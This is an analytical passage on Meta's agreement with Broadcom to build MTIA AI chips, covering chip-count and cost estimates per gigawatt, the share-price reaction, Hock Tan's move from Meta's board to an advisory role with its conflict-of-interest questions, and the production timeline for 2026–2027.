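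Knowing the agreement's penalties would make it clear how firm the commitment is. Some supply contracts require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity of goods even if it no longer wants them. Others let the buyer cancel for a fee, or compensate it for late deliveries. Meta has already abandoned plans for its own chips twice, in 2022 and in early 2026. If it can leave the Broadcom agreement cheaply, the gigawatt is closer to a forecast of what Meta will buy than to an order.

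Exclusivity could work in either direction. Meta might have promised to use only Broadcom for MTIA, which would weaken its position when it negotiates the price of later generations. There is some evidence that Meta is keeping its options open. In July, *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cited industry sources who expected Broadcom and Qualcomm, a large American chip designer, to remain Meta's key partners for AI chips in its data centres. They also described MediaTek as a clear partner and said that Arm, a British processor designer, was involved. These companies may be working on chips outside the MTIA family, so this doesn't rule out an exclusive agreement for MTIA. Broadcom also develops chips with Google, one of Meta's main competitors, and Meta would want to know that none of its ideas will end up in Google's TPUs.

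Regular reports to the US regulator only partly fill these gaps. A company can combine its purchase commitments to many suppliers into one total and black out sensitive terms in contracts it has to file. In its statement, Meta refers readers to its annual report only for risks and uncertainties, and says it has no obligation to update what it announced.

Ownership of the designs may matter most in the long run. Both companies say they are developing the chips together, which leaves open whether either could use the designs without the other. Meta probably owns the processing elements, since it had published much of their design before this agreement. If Broadcom owns the connection circuits, as is usual when a customer builds on a supplier's ready-made parts, Meta would have to replace them and retest the whole chip before it could take a finished MTIA chip to MediaTek or produce it alone.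 That could easily take longer than the six months Meta allows between generations.

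## What one gigawatt means in chips, electricity and money

Meta and Broadcom did not publish a chip count or a price for their first gigawatt, but the power figure allows rough estimates of both. One gigawatt would run about 400,000 to 550,000 of Meta's newer accelerators. It would probably bring Broadcom $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue, although one reading of Broadcom's own forecasts puts it closer to $12 billion.

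### From watts to chips

MTIA 500, the largest of the four chips that Meta announced in March, has a power rating of 1,700 watts. If the whole gigawatt went to these chips, it would run 588,000 of them:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts per chip ≈ 588,000 chips

That is an upper limit, because an accelerator also needs a CPU to manage it, switches to connect it and equipment to cool it, and some electricity turns to heat in the power supplies. If all this adds half as much again, each chip needs 2,550 watts:

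1,000,000,000 watts ÷ (1,700 × 1.5) watts per chip ≈ 392,000 chips

The extra 50% is an assumption. It would be right if, for example, the CPUs and networking added 25% to the accelerators' power, and cooling and electrical losses added 20% to that total (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5). Meta's specifications give the power rating of each chip but not of a complete rack.

The same calculation for MTIA 400, at 1,200 watts, gives at most 833,000 chips, or 556,000 with the extra 50% of power per chip. The table adds MTIA 450 and shows what a gigawatt of each chip could do, based on the lower chip count and the specifications that Zuhair reproduced. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a sextillion is a million quadrillion.

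| One gigawatt of | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, if they use all the power | 833,000 | 714,000 | 588,000 |
| Chips, if other equipment adds 50% | 556,000 | 476,000 | 392,000 |
| Combined memory speed, per second | 5.1 exabytes | 8.8 exabytes | 10.8 exabytes |
| Combined MX8 operations per second | 3.3 sextillion | 3.3 sextillion | 3.9 sextillion |

A gigawatt of MTIA 500s has 29% fewer chips than a gigawatt of MTIA 400s, but in total it can read memory 2.1 times as fast. It would therefore generate far more text, since memory speed is usually the limit for that task.

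The chip count depends most on what the companies mean by a gigawatt. SiliconANGLE describes it as the total electrical power required to run the hardware, which suggests that it covers more than the accelerators but leaves unclear whether it includes cooling. If other equipment adds 50% to the accelerators' power use, a gigawatt runs a third fewer chips than if it powered the accelerators alone.

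The choice of chip matters almost as much, since Meta could run 42% more MTIA 400s than MTIA 500s on the same power. Tan told analysts on 3 June that Broadcom had received the order for the first gigawatt and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Meta plans to deploy both the MTIA 450 and the MTIA 500 in large numbers that year, so the order is probably for one or both of them. If the two models split the power equally, Meta would get about 434,000 chips.

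Chips also tend to use less power than their rating. MTIA 200 typically used 65 watts of its rated 85. At the same ratio, an MTIA 500 would use 1,300 watts, and a gigawatt would run 513,000 of them, including the extra 50% for other equipment. Meta can't plan on all of that gain, because it has to leave room for times when many chips are busy at once.

Meta had already deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by March 2026, so the first gigawatt may not double the number it has installed. But each MTIA 500 can do 28 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an MTIA 200. With 72 chips in each scale-up group, 392,000 MTIA 500s would form about 5,400 groups.

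### The comparison with 750,000 homes

Several news reports, including a story carried by WDEZ, a radio station, wrote that a gigawatt could power roughly 750,000 American homes on average. This allows each home 1,333 watts:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 750,000 homes ≈ 1,333 watts per home

Over a year, that comes to about 11,700 kilowatt-hours, close to what an average American household uses. On the lower estimate of 392,000 chips, each MTIA 500 and its share of the other equipment would use nearly as much electricity as two homes.

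The comparison with 750,000 homes holds for total electricity use over a year, but not at any given moment. A home may draw several kilowatts on a hot evening and a few hundred watts at night, so together the homes would need much more than a gigawatt when everyone has the air conditioning on. A data centre's demand is steadier, and the grid has to meet it at all hours.

Running at full power for a year, the hardware would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, Meta would pay about $526 million a year, or $2.6 billion over five years. The five-year total is roughly a tenth of what the chips and networking are likely to cost. Meta can therefore afford the electricity fairly easily, but getting a gigawatt connected to a finished building is harder. Tan said in September that land, power and buildings determined when customers could start using new capacity.

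### How much Broadcom earns from a gigawatt

The best source for the price is Tan, who said on Broadcom's earnings call of 2 September that Broadcom's content came to "$20 to $30 billion per gigawatt" and that he expected it to stay at that level (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He was answering a question from Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho. The middle of the range, $25 billion, matches an estimate reported as Mizuho's own.

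"Content" here means whatever Broadcom sells for each gigawatt. Tan said in June that Meta's order includes both XPUs and networking. The price of an XPU evidently includes its HBM. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, told analysts that the growing amount of memory in XPUs was reducing the company's gross margin, which would happen if Broadcom bought the memory and resold it as part of the chip. Broadcom would therefore pass a good part of the $25 billion on to memory makers and TSMC.

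Meta has to pay separately for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, which Broadcom does not supply. It may also have to buy the ordinary memory that AI servers need from other companies, because Tan said that Broadcom does not necessarily supply it.

At $25 billion for 392,000 MTIA 500s, each chip would cost about $64,000, including its share of the networking. Across Tan's full range, the cost would be $51,000 to $77,000 per chip. Tan expected networking to provide around 30% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the longer run. If that share applied to Meta's order, each accelerator without networking would cost about $45,000.

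The range has gone up. In June Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, recalled that Broadcom had spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, and Tan replied that the figure would increase with each generation of chips. But earlier on the same call Tan had described dollars per gigawatt as "relatively stable", and he said much the same in September. The reason given was that newer chips cost more but also draw more power, so fewer of them fit into a gigawatt. For Meta, going from MTIA 400 to MTIA 500 reduces the number of chips per gigawatt by 29%, so the price of each chip would have to rise 42% to keep Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt the same.

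Broadcom's forecasts are hard to square with Tan's range. The company expected AI revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, or $345 billion in total. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the gigawatts that Tan had listed for the customers and got about 10 for 2027 and 20 for 2028:

$345 billion ÷ 30 gigawatts = $11.5 billion per gigawatt

Tan answered that the data centres might not be ready for all 30 gigawatts in those two years, and estimated that "somewhat less" would go into production. But at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, $345 billion pays for only 11.5 to 17 gigawatts, so roughly half of the total would have to come later. Some of the forecast revenue also comes from networking equipment for customers who don't use Broadcom's XPUs, so it would cover even fewer gigawatts.

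Tan also answered that Rasgon's low figure confirmed how much cheaper XPUs were than GPUs. That would make $11.5 billion a realistic price, yet later on the same call Tan gave a range of $20 billion to $30 billion. The range is better evidence for Meta's order because Tan gave it in direct answer to a question about the price, while Rasgon had to divide one forecast by another. But Buchalter noted that, by Tan's own account, the value of a gigawatt varies between projects, and Tan did not give a figure for Meta. A price below $20 billion is therefore quite possible.

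For Meta, $25 billion would be large but manageable. According to The Next Web, Zuckerberg said in January that Meta would spend up to $135 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, so the first gigawatt's chips and networking would cost a little under a fifth of that budget. Tan expected Meta to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which would bring Broadcom $60 billion to $90 billion at the same price per gigawatt.

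### Chips without racks

A supplier that sells complete racks earns more per gigawatt than one that sells only chips, because it also charges for the cabinets, power supplies and other parts. Broadcom had earlier indicated that it would supply complete AI systems to some customers. When an analyst asked about this on the June call, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips."

Tan did not exempt Meta, so the policy presumably covers MTIA, but it probably changed nothing for Meta. Meta had described its own chassis and rack for MTIA 400, 450 and 500 in March, before the agreement, and neither company's April announcement mentioned complete systems from Broadcom. "Chips" here also includes the networking chips in Meta's order.

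The decision would lower any estimate that assumed Broadcom would sell Meta whole racks. It does not lower Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion, which he gave three months later and which was higher than the earlier one. How strictly Broadcom applies the policy is slightly unclear, since Tan said in September that customers asked for capacity as chips "or in some cases, even in form of racks".

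Broadcom's shares fell about 14% the day after its June results, according to Miller's *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO) Posts Record AI Revenue, Shares Fall* (2026), which attributed the drop to the company not raising its forecast for the year and to its move away from complete systems.

### Prices for AMD and Nvidia hardware

AMD and Nvidia have also described their sales in dollars per gigawatt:

| Hardware | Supplier's revenue per gigawatt | Basis |
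|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's XPUs and networking | $20–30 billion | Tan, September 2026 |
| Broadcom's XPUs and networking | $11–12 billion | Rasgon's calculation from Broadcom's forecasts |
| AMD's Instinct GPUs for Meta | At least $10 billion | Lisa Su's "double digit billions" |
| Nvidia's Hopper systems | About $18 billion | Nvidia, as reported by SiliconANGLE |
| Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems | About $25 billion | Nvidia, as reported by SiliconANGLE |
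| Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems | About $40 billion | Nvidia, as reported by SiliconANGLE |

AMD's figure is only a minimum, but even the highest news estimate was about $17 billion, before subtracting the value of the AMD shares that Meta can earn. On these numbers, the AMD order may well cost less per gigawatt than the Broadcom order, even though custom chips are supposed to save money.

Nvidia's figures cover more equipment than Broadcom's. The $40 billion for Vera Rubin includes CPUs, GPUs, a processor made for language models, and several kinds of networking. Broadcom's content does not include the servers' CPUs, so the difference for comparable equipment is somewhat smaller than the $15 billion between $25 billion and $40 billion.

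None of these figures is the full cost of a gigawatt. On the June call, Ben Reitzes of Melius, citing remarks by Jensen Huang, said the total, including the infrastructure around the chips, was rising from a little over $50 billion towards $100 billion. A Broadcom deal for another customer gives some idea of the cost of custom hardware. In June, Broadcom and its financial partners closed $35 billion of funding for 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which the AI company Anthropic will use, though that sum may pay for more than Broadcom's own products.

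A lower price per gigawatt saves money only if the hardware does enough work with the power. Nvidia's hardware at $40 billion would have to do 1.6 times as much work per watt as MTIA at $25 billion to cost the same per unit of work. If the rest of the data centre costs $25 billion in both cases (an assumed figure), the totals are $65 billion and $50 billion, and the required ratio falls to 1.3. Meta also has to pay for its own chip designers and software for MTIA, which lowers it further. Tan said that an XPU built for a customer's own models costs less than half as much as a GPU, but he was making a sales argument about custom chips in general, and Broadcom gave no results for MTIA to support it.

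### The share-price reaction

The companies announced the agreement after the stock market closed on Tuesday 14 April. Broadcom's shares rose 3.2% in after-hours trading and Meta's rose 0.5%, according to *Why Did AVGO Stock Jump Over 3% In After-Hours Trading Today?* (Malik, 2026). The story carried by WDEZ reported a 3.5% rise for Broadcom and little change for Meta. After-hours prices change by the minute, so reports written at different times will differ slightly.

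These were the changes at the close on 15 April. Most come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), and the Nvidia figure comes from Suresh's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Climb To Record Highs* (2026).

| | Change on 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | +4.2%, to $396.72 |
| Meta | +1.6%, to $673.10 |
| Nvidia | +1.2% |
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | +0.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies | +1.6% |
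| PHLX Semiconductor Index | +0.2% |

Meta's shares did no better than the Nasdaq, so there is no clear sign that investors valued the company more highly because of the deal. Nvidia's shares rose more than the chip index, so investors evidently did not see the deal as a serious threat to Nvidia. Other news was lifting technology shares that day, especially hopes for an extended ceasefire between the United States and Iran.

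Broadcom's rise is harder to attribute to the market, and the deal is the obvious explanation. Broadcom's shares gained 4 percentage points more than the semiconductor index on a day when disappointing guidance from ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, weighed on AI-infrastructure shares.

Even so, the rise was smaller than several others that month. Daily prices from Stock Alarm, a website that tracks shares, show that Broadcom gained 6.2% on 7 April, 5.0% on 8 April and 4.7% on 10 April. Trading volume was higher on all three days than on 15 April. These gains began after Broadcom announced agreements with Google and Anthropic on 6 April, including 3.5 gigawatts of computing power for Anthropic. By the close on 14 April, before the news about Meta, Broadcom's shares had risen 21% from their 6 April close.

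### Analysts' readings

Most published opinions were favourable. In *Meta's MTIA Partnership With Broadcom Solidifies the Future of XPUs*, Burke (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, saw the deal as part of a broader move towards custom chips and towards designing the chip, the network and the rest of the system together.

Mizuho kept its buy rating on Broadcom and raised its estimate of the company's AI revenue to $132 billion by 2028, according to Particle's *Broadcom's AI Deals Lock In Demand as Analysts Raise Long-Term Targets*. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan saw potential for more than $120 billion. By September, Broadcom's own forecast for its 2028 financial year had reached $230 billion, well above both estimates. Most of that growth came from customers other than Meta. Of the roughly 30 gigawatts that Rasgon counted for 2027 and 2028, Meta accounts for 3 and Anthropic for about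 15.

Sceptics mostly questioned Broadcom's share price rather than its chips. A few days before the Meta announcement, Seaport Research had a neutral rating on Broadcom because of worries about its valuation, according to the financial news site Parameter. That objection gets stronger as the share price rises, however good the deal is. Investors had also worried in March about where Broadcom's revenue would come from. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs resets Broadcom stock forecast* credits the Google and Anthropic agreements with reassuring them.

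### How much the price move can show

Share prices move when news differs from what investors already expected. Tan had promised multiple gigawatts in March, so a first gigawatt was no surprise. In April, investors learned that the partnership might last until 2029, and Meta publicly confirmed the plan and gave a minimum size for its first phase. Meta's confirmation mattered because much of the reassurance after the February reports of trouble with MTIA had come from Tan.

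The size of the rise also suggests that investors were reacting to more than one gigawatt. Broadcom's stock gained $15.94 a share, which added about $79 billion to the value of its roughly 4.94 billion shares. The first gigawatt might bring in $25 billion of revenue. Broadcom's semiconductor business had an operating margin of about 62%, so the pre-tax profit would be at most around $15 billion, and probably less because custom accelerators earn lower margins than networking chips. Even three gigawatts at that rate would earn less than $50 billion.

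Investors may have been expecting many more gigawatts from Meta, or the deal may have made them more confident in Broadcom's forecasts for all its customers. Part of the gain may also have been a continuation of the rally that began on 7 April. One day's prices are not enough to separate these explanations. The share price also reflects investors' reaction to Tan's change of role at Meta, which the companies announced at the same time.

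## Hock Tan's move from Meta's board to an advisory role

When Meta and Broadcom reached their April agreement, Hock Tan was both Broadcom's chief executive and a Meta director. He left Meta's board at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026 to become an adviser on the company's chips. This ended a conflict of interest on the board, but Tan still runs the supplier whose products he advises Meta about. Because he is no longer a director, Meta may also stop publishing what it pays Broadcom just as the largest deliveries begin.

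### Two years as a director

Meta announced in February 2024 that Tan, who had run Broadcom since 2006, and John Arnold, a former energy trader, had joined its board (Meta, 2024). Zuckerberg said directors with "deep expertise in silicon and energy infrastructure" would help Meta carry out its long-term plans.

Meta hired a search firm to find new directors, but its management suggested Tan and Arnold, according to the proxy statement the company sent shareholders before its 2024 annual meeting (Meta, 2024). Meta was already buying parts and engineering work from Broadcom, so its managers had proposed that a supplier's chief executive help oversee them.

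Tan told Meta on 8 April 2026 that he would not stand for re-election. Meta disclosed this on 14 April, the day it announced the Broadcom agreement. US companies must report such a decision within four business days, which made 14 April the deadline, so Meta and Tan probably timed his notice to fit the announcement.

In its public statement, Meta attributed Tan's move to "the scale of this expanded partnership". Its notice to the securities regulator gives no reason for his decision, which is normal because the rules require an explanation only when a director leaves over a disagreement with the company.

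Tan served out his term on Meta's board. At the annual meeting, Meta's corporate secretary noted that Tan and another director, Tracey Travis, had retired from the board, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*. Shareholders re-elected the other twelve directors, as Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows, and Meta did not fill the two empty seats.

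### What Meta paid Broadcom

Meta buys Broadcom's components, partly through other companies, and pays Broadcom for design, development and engineering. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at about $2.3 billion. The *Proxy Paper* (2025) from Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, puts the 2024 total at about $987 million. Fintool's director profile, *Hock Tan*, gives the same amount for 2024.

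| | Meta's payments to Broadcom | Broadcom's revenue in its financial year | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $500 million | $35.8 billion | 1.4% |
| 2024 | $987 million | $51.6 billion | 1.9% |
| 2025 | $2.3 billion | $63.9 billion | 3.6% |

The payments grew 4.6-fold in two years. Meta publishes only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much was for MTIA and how much for networking equipment. The total also may not include all the Broadcom parts that Meta bought through other companies.

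At Tan's price of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, the first gigawatt under the April agreement would cost Meta roughly nine to thirteen times what it paid Broadcom in 2025.

### Why Meta could call Tan independent

Nasdaq, where Meta's shares are listed, has a two-part test for whether a director is independent. The first part sets fixed limits, one of which disqualifies an executive of any company that received more than 5% of its revenue, or $200,000 if that is higher, from the listed company in the current year or any of the past three. If a director passes, the board must then decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment.

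Tan passed the first part because Broadcom is large. Five per cent of its 2025 revenue was about $3.2 billion, more than the $2.3 billion it received from Meta. The same payments would have disqualified the head of any supplier with less than $46 billion in revenue.

On the second part, Meta's board decided that the Broadcom transactions did not interfere with Tan's judgment. It had reached the same conclusion in 2024, in almost identical words, when the payments were less than a quarter as large. Meta filed the 2026 finding on 16 April, two days after it announced the new agreement.

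The 2026 proxy statement gives much more detail about another director with a similar tie. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, is a lawyer at WilmerHale, which does legal work for Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Fees to WilmerHale Tick Up During Busy Litigation Year* (2026) estimated the firm's fees from Meta at $48 million to $64 million, or 3% to 4% of its revenue. Meta accounted for about the same share of Broadcom's revenue but paid Broadcom at least 35 times as much.

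Meta explained that Kimmitt is not a partner at WilmerHale, earns nothing from Meta's fees and has no say in whether Meta hires the firm. WilmerHale also keeps him away from its work for Meta. The board mentioned no comparable safeguards in its finding on Tan. Some would have been impossible, since Tan, as Broadcom's chief executive, could hardly stay out of one of its largest customer relationships.

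### The exemption for controlled companies

Nasdaq requires most of a company's directors to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group has more than half the votes. Meta qualifies because Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, which gave him about 61% of the voting power in 2025, according to Glass Lewis. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of independent directors anyway.

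The exemption does not cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent. Tan sat on that committee, and without the board's finding he would have had to give up that seat, though he could have remained a director. A separate federal rule bars audit committee members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company, so Tan could not have held both the seat and a paid advisory role.

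Meta's payments would probably have passed the 5% limit before long, and Tan would then have lost his independent status. Meta could provide about a tenth of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027 and 2028, based on analyst Stacy Rasgon's count of gigawatts. Broadcom also sells software and other chips, which lowers Meta's share of its total revenue, but probably not below 5%.

Nasdaq's rules therefore did not force Tan off the board in April 2026, but they help explain why Meta cited the scale of the partnership. AI hardware had also become one of Meta's largest expenses, so a director who had to sit out discussions of it would be of limited use.

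### Who reviewed the agreement

The April agreement was a related-party transaction, meaning business between a company and someone with influence over it, such as a director. Under Meta's policy, the audit committee must approve any such deal in advance if it is worth more than $120,000 and the director has a material interest in it. If the director is on the audit committee, either the director must step aside or the board's compensation, nominating and governance committee must review the deal instead.

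Nancy Killefer, Travis and Tan were the only members of the audit committee in April. If Tan stepped aside, only Killefer and Travis were left to review an agreement that may cost Meta tens of billions of dollars. The proxy statement does not state whether they reviewed it or whether Meta used the other committee. Although Meta filed the statement two days after the announcement, it does not give the agreement's value.

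A director who steps aside cannot vote on a deal, but the remaining members are still that director's colleagues. If Killefer and Travis did review the agreement, they were judging a deal with the company of someone they worked with on all the committee's other business. Tan's later departure removes this problem from future agreements but does not change how Meta approved this one.

Glass Lewis had objected to the arrangement a year earlier. It classed Tan as "affiliated" rather than independent, and argued that a company's choice of supplier "may be compromised" when it buys from a director's firm. It advised investors to withhold their votes from Tan because he sat on the audit committee, though it did not consider the Broadcom relationship alone reason enough to oppose him. Glass Lewis had asked the same questions about Kimmitt but was satisfied by the safeguards at WilmerHale.

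Most shareholders did not follow the advice. Meta (2025) reported 4.74 billion votes for Tan at the May 2025 meeting and 255 million withheld, or about 5%. Zuckerberg controlled around 3.4 billion of the votes for Tan if he supported him, in which case about 16% of the remaining votes were withheld. On the same assumption, the figure was about 45% for Marc Andreessen and for Peggy Alford, whom Glass Lewis opposed for other reasons. Investors evidently had stronger complaints about Meta's board than Tan's link to Broadcom.

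Tan's departure resolved Glass Lewis's objection. Alford and Arnold were due to join the audit committee in May 2026, which would give it three members, none from Broadcom.

### What the adviser will do

Meta wrote that Tan would provide guidance on its "custom silicon roadmap" and "help shape the future of our infrastructure investments". Broadcom already does something close to the first task as Meta's supplier. The second is much broader, because Meta's infrastructure also includes GPUs and networking equipment from Broadcom's competitors. Tan could therefore influence how much of its budget Meta spends on Broadcom's products.

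The announcement does not mention pay, how long Tan will serve or any limits on what he may see. The related-party section of the 2026 proxy statement does not list an advisory contract either. Since Meta has to list deals above $120,000 with a serving director, it had probably not agreed by mid-April to pay Tan more than that. It could have settled the terms later.

As a director, Tan received $101,731 in cash for 2024 and shares worth about $1.8 million when Meta granted them, according to Fintool. Some of those shares were due to vest (become his) over four years, and he left the board after a little more than two. Meta did not say in its announcement whether he keeps the unvested shares.

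Meta can also pay advisers in shares. A subcommittee approves such grants, and any of its three members, who include chief financial officer Susan Li, can act alone. Meta could therefore give Tan shares without a vote of the full board, and it would not have to publish the grant as it does for a director.

However, Tan's advisory pay from Meta matters less than the missing limits. His main financial interest is in Broadcom's sales, and even a grant as large as the one in 2024 would be trivial beside the $20 billion or more that Broadcom might receive for each extra gigawatt.

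Meta has moved people between its board and advisory roles before. Dina Powell McCormick left the board in 2025, became an adviser and then joined Meta as president in 2026. Two current directors, Patrick Collison and Charles Songhurst, previously belonged to the Meta Advisory Group, a panel of outsiders that managers consult about technology and products. Tan's case differs because he runs one of Meta's main suppliers.

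### The value of the advice and the risk of bias

The best argument for the arrangement is Tan's knowledge of custom accelerators, which few people match. Broadcom develops them for several of the largest AI companies, so he knows which kinds of design tend to run late or cost too much. Meta could use his experience, having cancelled its most advanced training chip only weeks before the agreement, after problems with an overambitious design and unfinished software.

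Tan also has no vote at Meta. Meta's managers decide what to buy, and its engineers know enough about chips to challenge advice that seems wrong. Broadcom would have to learn much of Meta's roadmap even if Tan weren't an adviser, because it helps design the chips. Broadcom could also lose later orders if he gave bad advice, since Meta has other suppliers and has abandoned chip projects before.

But Tan no longer owes a director's duty of loyalty to both companies. Meta is a Delaware company, so it cannot release its directors from liability for breaching that duty. As an adviser, Tan owes Meta mainly what his contract requires, while he must still act in the interests of Broadcom and its shareholders.

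Tan's advice could be sincere and still favor Broadcom. He might recommend Broadcom's connection circuits for the next MTIA chip because he knows them best, but each generation that uses them would make it harder for Meta to switch to another design partner. He might also encourage Meta to order more custom chips and fewer GPUs, which would benefit Broadcom whether or not it was right for Meta. Meta's engineers can check whether a circuit works, but they would find it harder to check a forecast of how many chips the company will need in 2029.

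The role also poses a risk to Meta's confidential information. On 6 April, two days before Tan told Meta of his decision, Broadcom disclosed long-term agreements to develop and supply Google's TPUs through 2031, according to a summary of Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Tan may learn Meta's plans several years ahead, and he cannot forget them when he plans products for a competitor such as Google. Companies that share a supplier always face some of this risk, but they don't usually ask the supplier's chief executive to help shape their investments.

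Rival suppliers' bids are even more sensitive. If Tan saw what MediaTek or Nvidia had offered Meta, Broadcom would know how high it could set its own price. Meta could prevent this by keeping him out of discussions about competing offers and Broadcom's contracts, much as WilmerHale keeps Kimmitt away from its work for Meta. Tan's advice would probably be worth the remaining risk if Meta had such a rule, but otherwise Meta would be giving Broadcom a strong advantage in every negotiation. Meta may well have such a rule, but it did not describe one in its announcement.

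### The end of yearly disclosure

Meta published its payments to Broadcom only because Tan was a director. The federal disclosure rule covers directors, board candidates, executive officers, shareholders with more than 5% of the stock, and the families of all these people, but it does not cover advisers.

Tan was a director for almost five months of 2026, so Meta should still report that year's payments in its 2027 proxy statement. It probably won't have to report payments made in 2027. Broadcom expects to start delivering the first gigawatt in the second half of 2027, so the public record of payments could end just before they rise most sharply.

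Broadcom's accounts may provide some of the missing information. US accounting rules require a company to report any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, but it does not have to name the customer. Meta could also choose to keep publishing the figure.

Meta's internal policy on related-party transactions covers the same groups of people as the federal rule. Now that Tan has left the board, the audit committee no longer has to approve new agreements with Broadcom under that policy, including any for capacity beyond the first gigawatt.

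## May to December 2026: production and deliveries

By early June 2026 Meta had ordered its first gigawatt of hardware from Broadcom. Over the summer it scheduled its next MTIA chip for manufacturing and began testing the one after that. As of early December, Meta had reported production use only of MTIA 300 and older chips, and there was no public confirmation that a newer MTIA chip was in regular use in its data centres.

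### June: an order for the first gigawatt

Tan first gave a figure for the whole Meta programme on Broadcom's 3 June earnings call. Broadcom expected to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat. It had already received the order for the first gigawatt and would start delivering in the second half of 2027.

The order means Meta is buying hardware and not only developing chips, which the April statements had left unclear. The order's cancellation terms are still private. The other two gigawatts were less firm, since Tan only "expected" to deploy them and did not mention an order. He described OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 as a "contractual commitment".

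Deliveries could begin in May 2027 rather than July if Tan meant the second half of Broadcom's financial year, which starts in early November. Either way, Meta placed the order about a year ahead. Tan said customers were ordering early because they also had to arrange memory, electricity and buildings before they could use the chips.

Broadcom's orders are weak evidence about the price. The company booked a little over $30 billion in orders for AI chips and networking in the quarter that ended in early May. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, Meta's order alone would have made up most of that, even though Broadcom also signed large agreements with Google and Anthropic that quarter. The price was probably closer to the lower estimate of about $12 billion, unless Meta placed its order after the quarter ended or Broadcom books such orders in stages.

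### July: Meta schedules Iris for September

Paul, Cherney and Nellis (2026) reported in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* that, according to an internal Meta memo seen by Reuters, testing of the chip code-named Iris had taken only six weeks and found no major problems. They saw this as a good sign for a programme that had "floundered" since it began. Meta declined to comment.

The story does not give Iris an MTIA number, but Iris is almost certainly MTIA 400. Paul and colleagues wrote that Meta had unveiled Iris in March under its technical name, along with three other chips, so it must be MTIA 300, 400, 450 or 500. The other three do not fit because MTIA 300 was already in production in March, reports in September gave MTIA 450 the name Arke, and Meta did not plan to deploy MTIA 500 until later in 2027.

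Reuters wrote that nobody had previously reported the end of Iris's testing, but Meta had announced in March that MTIA 400 had finished its laboratory tests. Reuters may not have connected the two names, or Meta may have tested a revised version of the chip in the spring.

Iris missed its original target of starting mass production by the end of 2025. A start in September 2026 would be about nine months late. Large numbers would then reach data centres only around the turn of the year. Meta plans to deploy MTIA 450 within months of that, so Iris would be its newest chip for only a short time.

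### Seven gigawatts in 2026 and fourteen in 2027

The same memo gave a target for all of Meta's computing, including the GPUs it buys from Nvidia and AMD. Meta planned to deploy 7 gigawatts in 2026 and double that in 2027. This could mean Meta would install 7 gigawatts of new hardware in 2026 and another 14 in 2027, or that its total capacity would reach 7 gigawatts and then 14. Reuters used the second reading when it wrote that Meta would raise its "overall computing power" to 14 gigawatts.

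Meta's budget also supports the second reading. Paul and colleagues wrote that the company expected to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If that money paid for 7 new gigawatts, each would cost about $21 billion:

$145 billion ÷ 7 gigawatts ≈ $21 billion per gigawatt

A gigawatt of data center capacity, including the building and power supply, costs a little over $50 billion, according to figures that analyst Ben Reitzes cited in June. At that price, $145 billion would pay for fewer than three gigawatts, so the 7 gigawatts probably include capacity that Meta built in earlier years, and perhaps some that it rents.

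Even on this more modest reading, the 2027 target is very ambitious. Meta would have to add 7 gigawatts in a single year, which would cost about $350 billion at the same price per gigawatt, or 2.4 times the top of its 2026 budget. It could spread the cost by renting data centres, and some of its 2026 spending will have gone into buildings that open in 2027. But Meta has also had trouble installing hardware quickly. According to the memo, adopting the latest GPUs at Meta's size "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time".

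The budget had grown since January, when Zuckerberg gave an upper limit of $135 billion. Part of the extra $10 billion may be going to higher component prices rather than more computing power, since Paul and colleagues reported that prices for memory and other chips had risen fast. Meta had signed multi-year supply agreements with Samsung for memory, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fibre-optic equipment.

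MTIA accounts for a small part of this expansion. The first gigawatt from Broadcom would be about 7% of a 14-gigawatt total, and some of it will probably arrive after 2027.

### September: Arke in testing, Astrid to follow

In mid-September several news sites reported on Arke and Astrid, the two chips that follow Iris. Meta was testing Arke and planned to deploy both chips in 2027. The News International identified Arke as MTIA 450, the third generation of the current project. Astrid is presumably MTIA 500, the only other chip in the March plan with a 2027 date. Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *Meta развернёт собственные ИИ-чипы MTIA 450 в дата-центрах*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that Arke would reach data centres in the first half of 2027.

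In March, Meta planned to deploy MTIA 450 in "early 2027". The first half of 2027 is a slightly looser date, because the chip could slip by several months, until the end of June, and still count as on time.

The four chips had reached very different stages:

| Chip | Code name | Latest reported stage | Next step in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Not public | In production use since March 2026 or earlier | More deployment |
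| MTIA 400 | Iris (inferred) | Testing finished | Manufacturing from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 | Arke | In testing in September 2026 | In data centres in the first half of 2027 |
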